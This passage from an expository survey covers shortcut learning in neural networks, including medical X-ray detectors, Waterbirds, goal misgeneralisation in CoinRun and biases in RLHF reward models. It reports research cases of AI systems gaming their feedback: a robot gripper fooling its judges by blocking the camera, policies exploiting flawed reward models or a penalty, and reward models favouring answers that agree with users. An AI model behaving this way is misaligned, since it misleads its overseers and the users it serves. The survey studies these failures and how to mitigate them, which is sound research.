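The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on new images from the same two hospitals and the worse it scored on images from Indiana. The rise in the third column is much larger than chance would plausibly produce, but the fall in the fourth column is less certain because the margins of error for Indiana overlap.

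Using data from a single hospital would not remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were in inverted colours.

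### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical detector. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. For a fairer test, they made a second dataset entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, although its negative images came from one hospital and its positive ones from several.

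DeGrave and colleagues trained a network on each of two datasets. Both networks had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other dataset, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better. Counting Spanish images as positive only when a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them did not help either.

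The researchers then edited images to find out what the networks relied on. In one test, they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image and fell from 99.995% to 98.8% for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The test shows that the network used the markers, but one pair of images is too few to tell how much they mattered overall.

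The networks could probably detect some real disease as well. DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, and it clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does. It also changed the markers and the edges of the picture.

Testing a network at a new hospital reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays had passed through the chest, at new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital, using it raises the network's score at both. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube. A network may learn to detect the tube, and could then do well at every hospital that tests it on treated patients but miss untreated patients who arrive at an emergency department.

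Better data collection removes some of these shortcuts. In the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing a network's design made little difference, but changing the data made a large one. Janizek's team recommends that every hospital supply both positive and negative cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

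Even so, a model can perform worse on other data from the institution where it was trained. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a longer period. A shortcut may not be the cause, since the patients could also have changed. Outside medicine, the 2025 SpuriVerse tests mentioned earlier suggest that more general vision-language models also rely on misleading cues.

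### Equal scores, different behaviour

Using the hospital as a cue improved the pneumonia network's test score, so training favored it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies underspecification in cases where the intended solution scores as well as any other on held-out data, but training may still return a different one. This becomes a problem when models with equal scores behave differently under other conditions.

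D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Each infected person passes the disease to β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well. But with the first pair, 30% of the population is infected at the peak, compared with only 4.5% with the second. They found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

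The starting point matters in deep networks too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights, among other things. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

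The spread was much smaller on some other tests, at 0.8 points for low-contrast pictures and 0.2 for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Although the networks were about equally accurate on ObjectNet, any two of them gave different labels to 51% of its pictures on average, compared with 25% of ordinary test pictures of the same kinds of object. The accuracy of a larger network with far more pretraining data also varied, by 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures compared with 0.1 on the usual test.

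The seed can affect how much a language model relies on a shortcut. In one experiment, researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models all did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other jobs. Across the models, the correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models therefore relied on gender much more than others, and their test scores gave little indication of which.

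D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a network that detects eye disease. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the usual test. Across ten versions of a skin-disease network, accuracy seemed to vary more for some skin types than others, but much of that difference could be chance because the groups were small.

Developers commonly train several models and keep the one with the best test score. If that score is uncorrelated with performance under new conditions, this method works no better under those conditions than choosing at random, and if the correlation is weak, it works only slightly better. In one study, D'Amour and colleagues used 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genes. The correlation between the models' performance on British and "non-British" patients was 0.135. If scores follow a normal distribution,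 the best of 50 models on one group is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above average on that group, but with a correlation of 0.135 it would be only about 0.3 above average on the other.

A safety test of one trained model is therefore weak evidence about the next model trained the same way. Developers would need to repeat the test after each retraining, and they can only test for differences they have thought of.

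### Waterbirds and the worst group

When people do know the shortcut, they can measure its effect by dividing the data into groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose, made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds in the training data appear on the matching background. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handles worst.

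Such failures barely change average accuracy. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. If test results are weighted in the same proportions, a network that misclassifies every waterbird on land loses only 1.2 percentage points. In Sagawa and colleagues' first experiment, an ordinary network scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% in its worst group.

Group-robust training replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst group:

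minimise over the weights w: max over groups g of [average loss in group g]

The table compares two possible rules, using invented losses.

| Group | Training pictures | Loss if the network uses the background | Loss if it uses the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

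The background rule has a lower average loss than the bird rule (0.12 versus 0.20), so ordinary training favors it. But its worst-group loss is much higher (2.30 versus 0.20), so minimizing worst-group loss favors the bird rule. In practice, the procedure gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses, so that their examples change the network more.

The formula alone does not help much with a large network, because such a network can memorise all 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves little to improve. On the task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, ordinary and group-robust training both scored 41.1% in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation with very strong weight decay or by stopping training early. With strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for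 group-robust training and 21.3% for ordinary training, which no longer fit the rare groups once it could not memorise them.

Small groups are still easier to memorise, so the researchers also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With this and further tuning, group-robust training reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

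The method requires someone to name the shortcut in advance and label every training picture with its group. It also protects only against changes in how common the groups are. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a small Waterbirds group, and most of the methods it compared did notably worse there. The paper also notes that three species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds, so some apparent errors on this dataset are correct answers.

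### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that retraining only a network's last layer is often enough, whereas group-robust training changes the whole network. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. The earlier layers stayed the same, so the new layer could only reweight features the network already encoded.

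They tried this on four datasets. Waterbirds and CelebA contain pictures. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | New last layer |
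|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

So the ordinary networks encoded much of the information they needed but relied on the wrong features. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped classify the common groups.

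Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had the matching background. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. But the network had already been trained on ImageNet, so its ability to recognise birds may have come largely from there.

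Pretraining does not fully explain these results. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a digit in the top half and an item of clothing in the bottom half. Each half predicted the label perfectly, but the networks relied on the digit so completely that they scored 0% when the halves disagreed. A new last layer could still distinguish the clothing well. When cars and trucks replaced the clothing, a new last layer worked well only if the digit did not match the label in at least a few training pictures. Shah and colleagues had concluded from similar pictures that networks ignore complex features. Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that networks often encode such features without relying on them, at least when the features are not too hard to learn.

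*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) measured the limit on a similar task that paired digits with photographs. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, training a new last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, while a network trained without the shortcut reached 88%. The network trained with the shortcut could still distinguish animals from vehicles almost perfectly, so it had mainly lost the finer distinctions.

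*Freeze then Train* (2022) derives a condition under which the method should work. Ordinary training learns the intended feature well if that feature predicts the label with much less noise than the shortcut does. If the intended feature is the noisier one, training can make the network's features worse than they were after pretraining. This is a bad sign for learning from human judgements, because raters' mistakes can make "is true" a noisier feature than "looks true to the rater".

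*Complexity Matters* (2024) found that retraining the last layer mostly reduces the weight on units that carry the shortcut relative to those that carry the intended feature, so some reliance on the shortcut can remain. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

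Kirichenko and colleagues' own work on texture shows a similar limit. When they retrained only ResNet-50's last layer on the repainted ImageNet pictures described earlier, its preference for shape rose from 21% to 34%, well short of the 81% reached by training the whole network on them. Even so, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for improving accuracy on the worst-performing group.

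### When nobody knows the shortcut

Balancing the groups requires knowing what the shortcut is. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method for cases where the shortcut is unknown. A network is trained to find several solutions that fit the data, and a person then judges cases where those solutions disagree.

The network has one shared body and several output layers, called heads. Each head learns to predict the labels of the training pictures. The network also receives unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, and training pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions on them. If the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may learn to use the animal and another the background. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, and keeps the head with the most correct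 answers.

The full objective adds three terms:

sum of the heads' losses on labelled data + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × penalty for an implausible mix of labels

Mutual information measures how much knowing one head's prediction helps to predict another's. Suppose the new pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. An animal head and a background head agree on half of them, and knowing one prediction doesn't help to predict the other, so the mutual information is 0. If both heads use the animal, it is 0.69, whether they always agree or always give opposite answers. Lee and colleagues do not simply reward disagreement, since two heads could disagree on every picture and still use the same feature. The last term stops a head from labelling every new picture a cow.

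The method did well when the shortcut predicted the training labels perfectly. With 4 labelled examples from the new conditions, it beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. On Waterbirds, it improved worst-group accuracy by more than 15% over earlier methods when none of the methods were tuned using information about the backgrounds.

These results hold only if more than one solution fits the training data well, one of the heads finds the intended solution, and the unlabelled pictures include cases where the solutions disagree. If nearly all cows in the new pictures still stand on grass, an animal head and a background head will usually agree, and the penalty may push them towards other features. With many possible shortcuts, two heads may both miss the intended feature. Lee and colleagues trained up to 20 heads, but only on points in a plane.

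Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) uses a similar method with separate networks, and *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts it to work without a separate set of unlabelled examples. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trains a group of language models to predict text well together while differing from their combined prediction. Models that make different predictions compute different functions, but those functions may still use the same features, as Lee and colleagues' example of opposite heads shows.

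*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes a method that generates several concept-based explanations of the data and lets an expert pick the one easiest to interpret. In experiments, the method found many of the concepts that the researchers knew to be correct. But the explanation that is easiest to interpret may not be the one people meant.

All these methods work best when a person can settle the disputed cases. People can easily do this for a photo of a cow in a desert, and a radiologist can often do it for an X-ray. It is much harder if one head has learned to predict whether a statement is true and another whether it looks true to the rater. The two heads disagree exactly where the rater is mistaken, so the rater's labels would select the wrong head.

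## What is learned when goals are inferred from rewards and human comparisons

Labels for cows and pneumonia name what people want the network to detect, but nobody can label a photograph or a sentence with a person's goals. A system has to infer those goals from what people do, from a reward that a programmer defines, or from people's choices between two outputs. Each of these is usually consistent with more than one goal, just as the same training data can be consistent with more than one classifier.

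### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observation alone cannot determine what someone wants. They divide a person's behaviour into two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents the goal by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a goal into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) equals the observed behaviour.

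Suppose a woman wants to eat healthily but buys a chocolate bar every afternoon and regrets it. At least five pairs fit what she does.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Good health | Chooses well, except when tired in the afternoon |
| None (every action is worth 0) | Produces exactly this behaviour, whatever the goal |
| 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
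| −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Bad health | Does what the first planner would do for the opposite goal |

Most people would accept only the first pair. The middle three are degenerate, meaning they only restate her behaviour. But all five make the same predictions in every situation, so watching her for longer would not show which is right. An assistant that believed the fifth pair would work against her health.

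When explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the behaviour takes a program of 10,000 bits. A few more instructions can apply its planner to its goal to get the behaviour, then repackage that behaviour as any of the degenerate pairs. If those instructions take 100 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 10,100. A realistic pair also has to specify how strong each of the woman's biases is and when it applies, which probably takes many more bits. Reversing the signs of both goal and planner takes very little code, so the last pair in the table is about as simple as the first.

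Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about reversed signs, assuming the programming language can express such operations briefly. They only conjecture that a realistic pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this with evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person.

Learning what people want from their behavior may still be possible. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions that did not come from observation, and a machine could be given similar ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes assuming that a person plans in the same way across many tasks, so that a system can learn that person's planning habits from all of the tasks together. Even then, someone who pursues a goal perfectly looks the same as someone who pursues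 the opposite goal as badly as possible. The method therefore also needs another assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want.

That modest assumption resolves the reversed signs, but it does not determine which of the woman's choices are mistakes. A common version treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and make errors at random. Armstrong and Mindermann object that many human errors are systematic. A system that assumes random errors will treat a mistake people make repeatedly as evidence of what they want.

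### The right reward and the wrong destination

Even when a programmer defines the reward, so the system does not have to infer it, the system can still learn behaviour that fits a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the levels varied but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

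When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in contrast to a failure of capability, in which the agent would have got stuck or died. The difference matters for safety because an agent that stays competent can do more damage pursuing the wrong goal.

An agent that runs to the end of a level could have learned to move right or to go to the wall. To test which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right through it. But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So in the same training run, the agent's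 behavior and its critic had come to rely on different substitutes for the coin.

Agents became much more likely to collect a moved coin when just 2% of the training levels had coins in random places, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

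A little variation in training does not always teach an agent the intended goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse learned to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training, the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, and when keys later became plentiful, they went out of their way to collect all of them, including those they had no use for. Picking up keys had predicted reward well in training, and it happened sooner than opening chests.

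*CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin even though every training level had it at the right-hand end. The agent then continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no reward information. Like the method of training several heads to disagree on unlabelled pictures, this approach needs access to situations that distinguish between the possible goals.

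### Learning a reward from comparisons

For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer, nobody can write the reward down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons instead. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the clip that better matched the instructions. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and a second network, the policy, learned to get high scores from the reward model.

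The reward model gives each clip or answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person will choose A over B:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted probability that a person chooses one clip over another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the chosen clip scores 1 higher, and 88% when it scores 2 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice a person made. When people called two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues counted half a choice for each. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

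The formula is a version of the noisily rational planner. It assumes that people tend to choose what they want, which rules out inferring the opposite of their goal, but it also assumes that their errors are random.

The method works well with little data. In several simulated robot tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Developers of language models use the same approach, with a reward model that scores whole answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, or have it write several and keep the one that scores highest.

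Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as the policy improved. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on endlessly.

New comparisons cannot correct an error that the judges share. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same project, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people judging the clips. They chose clips in which the robot seemed to hold the object, and the reward model learned from those choices. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. DeepMind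 (2020) used the case to illustrate how inaccurate human feedback can mislead a reward model.

### When quality and length rise together

A reward model can also go wrong when the judges make no mistakes. Suppose a reward model scores answers by two features:

r = w₁ × quality + w₂ × length

Suppose also that each answer's quality value equals its length value, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and that people always choose the better answer. Raising both features by 1 raises the score by w₁ + w₂, so the comparisons can determine only the sum of the weights. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same probability for every choice and therefore have the same loss.

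The two reward models give different scores to an answer made only of padding, with length 5 and quality 0. It scores 0 with the weights (1, 0) but 5 with (0, 1), higher than the best answer in the data, which scores 3. A policy trained on the second reward model would learn to write padding, because 50 units of it would score 50.

Training is unlikely to end at either extreme. If both weights start at zero, they receive the same update at every step and stay equal. With weights of 0.5 each, the empty answer of length 5 scores 2.5, which is less than 3, but one of length 7 scores 3.5. A policy can therefore exploit even partial reliance on length if it can make answers long enough. If length took larger values than quality, it would have even more influence because of the availability effect described earlier.

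A single comparison between a short good answer and a long bad one would provide a lot of information about whether people prefer quality or length. If people choose the short good answer, (3, 1), over the long bad one, (1, 3), the loss on that choice is 0.13 with the weights (1, 0), which count only quality, and 2.13 with (0, 1), which count only length.

A cow classifier fails when someone happens to photograph a cow on a beach. With a reward model, training a policy against it causes the distribution shift, and tends to push the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

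### Failures with faultless judges

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how reward models fail when human bias plays no part. They used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, which a program used to make 52,326 comparisons. They trained one policy on the resulting reward model and another on the true reward.

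| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on the reward model | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the worse policy higher than the better one. The policies had therefore done what it rewarded, so the fault was in the reward model.

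The feeding robot is the clearest case. In almost all the training examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the spoon's position minus the mouth's position worked about as well as the distance between them. But this difference keeps falling once the spoon has passed the mouth, so the reward model gave even higher scores for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movements were slightly more common in good examples, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it faster than anything in the training data.

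Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help the feeding robot, because the reward model had misused the spoon's position, which is relevant to the task.

Random errors in the comparisons made the policies much worse, although the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. One set of reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. This shows that accuracy on held-out comparisons is poor evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise. The figures are weak evidence of how often reward models for language fail, because these were small networks that received lists of positions and speeds.

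### Length, formatting and agreement

Researchers have run many similar tests on reward models for language. In the best ones, they change one property of an answer and check whether the score changes.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested six open reward models on RM-Bench, where models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer whose formatting varies. On average, they chose the correct answer 74% of the time when both answers had the same formatting, 88% when the correct answer was better formatted, and 46% when the incorrect one was (34% for the worst model). Adding a few polite phrases to the incorrect answers also reduced one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%.

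*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. It added "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer, to multiple-choice questions, and measured how often a model that had favoured the right answer switched to the user's. Across five reward models, the rate ranged from 25% to 87% on mathematics problems and from 12% to 58% on a set of factual questions. In the one family tested at two sizes, the model with 8 billion parameters switched less often than the one with 0.6 billion on all four sets of questions.

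*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examined the effect with free-form answers. It used questions that contained a misconception, sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. For a significant share of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Training on those scores would therefore push a language model towards confirming the misconception.

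Length is harder to judge because longer answers often contain more information, so some correlation between length and reward is legitimate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that scores rise with length when the extra words are informative, and that in one ordinary reward model the rise levels off after roughly 100 tokens (word fragments). The paper also cites evidence that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when it expresses more confidence.

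Small changes of wording can reverse a reward model's choice. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that, in an example about the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, a reward model favoured "August 2, 1776" over "July 4, 1776" until the researchers added a warning that the first answer might be harmful or misleading and a note that the second was helpful and safe. They also reversed choices by rewording the parts of answers to which the score was most sensitive. The study links these failures to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in images. The rewordings fit that comparison better than the added warning and note do, since a person who did not know the date might also trust the answer with the reassuring note.

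Another approach is to look for suspicious patterns in the comparisons themselves. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns, such as "contains a Markdown header", and express each as a short piece of code. They ran the code on every example and kept the patterns that reliably predicted the label. In RewardBench2, a collection of comparisons for testing reward models, they found such patterns in five of the six subsets. The strongest in the safety subset was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161 (a ratio of 1 would mean no association with the label). Length had an odds ratio of 2.0 in a subset designed to avoid such cues.

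These figures describe only the data, because Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model on these patterns. Their experiments with other classifiers show that a network may not rely on a pattern in its data. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10, but removing it had no reliable effect on either of the two networks they tested. Of the ten patterns they found in that task, one network relied on nine and the other on six. An apologetic refusal may also be what people want in reply to a dangerous request. Still, a reward model could score well on parts of RewardBench2 by using such patterns.

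### Biases of the judges and biases of the model

None of these tests shows where a bias came from. A reward model may favour well-formatted wrong answers because the people who made its training data did too. Or those people may have judged only correctness, while correct answers in the data happened to be better formatted. In the two-feature example, if raters give length a weight of 0.3, a reward model that predicts them perfectly will also give it 0.3, and more comparisons will only make that estimate more precise. If raters give length no weight, comparisons in which the longer answer is not the better one will move the model's weight on length towards zero.

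Researchers could tell these cases apart by showing people the same altered pairs they show the reward model. If formatting sways people equally, at least part of the bias comes from them. If it sways only the reward model, the bias arose in training. RM-Bench scores reward models against correct answers rather than raters' choices, so Sun and colleagues' figures combine both sources of bias.

The problems with the gripper and the feeding robot need different remedies. The people judging the gripper needed a better view, because more comparisons from the same view would have repeated their mistake. The comparisons for the feeding robot were all correct, but almost none showed a spoon behind a patient's head, so it needed more that did.

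### Adding tied pairs

One remedy is to add pairs of equally good answers that differ in style and label them as ties. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) analyse this remedy for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They divide features into core ones, which determine the preference, and spurious ones. A spurious feature can gain influence because it predicts the preferred answer directly or because it is correlated with a core feature. More comparisons from the same source do not remove either cause.

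In the earlier example, a useful tie would pair the answer (2, 2) with (2, 5), which has the same quality but is longer. The weights (1, 0) give each answer a 50% chance of winning, for a loss of 0.69. The weights (0, 1) give the longer answer a 95% chance, and since each answer counts as the winner half the time, the loss is 1.55. Training now favors the weights that reward quality, because their loss is lower.

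Some ties are more useful than others. If m is the difference between the scores that the current model gives to the two answers, the tie pushes the model with a strength proportional to

tanh(m / 2)

This is zero when the model already scores the answers equally. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest differences, and report that this reduces reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection while using fewer ties. Their proof that this is the best choice assumes a simple model and normally distributed differences in style. When several spurious features are correlated, an individual tie can increase reliance on them.

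Tied pairs can also counteract a bias that the raters share, because the labels come from how the pairs were made, not from the raters. But whoever makes the pairs has to know which feature to vary and be able to vary it without changing the quality. This is easy for Markdown, but it is much harder to write two equally true answers when only one looks true, and anyone who can do this reliably already knows more than the rater.

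### Removing style from the reward model

Other methods change how a trained reward model computes its score, without changing the training data. Sun and colleagues wrote 500 answers in two versions, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text with the same words. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the reward model's activations into features and chose the ten that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. They then set those ten to zero whenever the model scored an answer. Most of the features that responded to formatting were in the first few layers. For comparison, they also tried subtracting the average difference in activations between the formatted and plain versions directly from the model's activations.

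The table gives the average accuracy of the six reward models.

| Which answer is better formatted | Unchanged | Ten features removed | Average difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| The incorrect one | 46.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

If formatting had no influence, all three figures in a column would be about the same. Removing the ten features reduced the gap between the first and last rows from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of the effect remained. The method seems to do little harm, since accuracy barely changed when the formatting was equal.

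Subtracting the average difference made the models nearly useless. Two of them then favoured plain text so strongly that they were right only about 20% of the time when the correct answer was better formatted. Sun and colleagues conclude that splitting the activations into sparse features is necessary. Their comparison does not quite establish this, because the simpler method subtracts the full difference even from plain answers, which have no formatting to remove. A version that subtracted less might have done better.

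*One Bias After Another* used a gentler method to reduce reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user. It found the direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing, and removed only that direction. The results were mixed. On one set of questions, the rate at which a reward model switched to the user's wrong answer fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. For another reward model, the rate fell from 50.0% to 36.2% on general knowledge but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on mathematics. Agreement is probably harder to isolate than Markdown because a user's opinion is sometimes good evidence about the answer.

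*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead starts from five properties that a program can count, such as the number of characters and paragraph breaks, and corrects for them when the reward model scores an answer. This requires no guess about which internal features carry the bias, but it applies only to biases involving properties that someone has thought to count.

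Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers block one way of raising the score, optimisation shifts to others. It cites an experiment in which training a policy to exploit only length or only agreement made it worse on both, and a detector trained to spot one exploit also spotted the other. If a reward model represents these biases so similarly, developers who correct for length should check whether agreement with the user has increased.

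### Supplying the missing cause

A reward model may rely on style because it cannot learn the property people care about. Tien and colleagues found that the scratching robot continued to fail with more data, a larger reward model, perfect comparisons and no irrelevant inputs. Scratching depends on several conditions at once, including contact, movement and limited force, and the reward model did not learn the combination. Performance improved drastically when they gave the reward model an added input showing whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

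In another test, they hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the reward model needed this information but the policy did not.

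These remedies depend on someone being able to name and measure the missing cause. That is possible in a simulated scratching task. For answers to factual questions, the missing cause may be whether the answer is true, and a developer who could measure that for every answer would have little need for a reward model.

Tien and colleagues also penalised the policy for behaving differently from the examples the reward model had learned from. In their experiment, this made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well.

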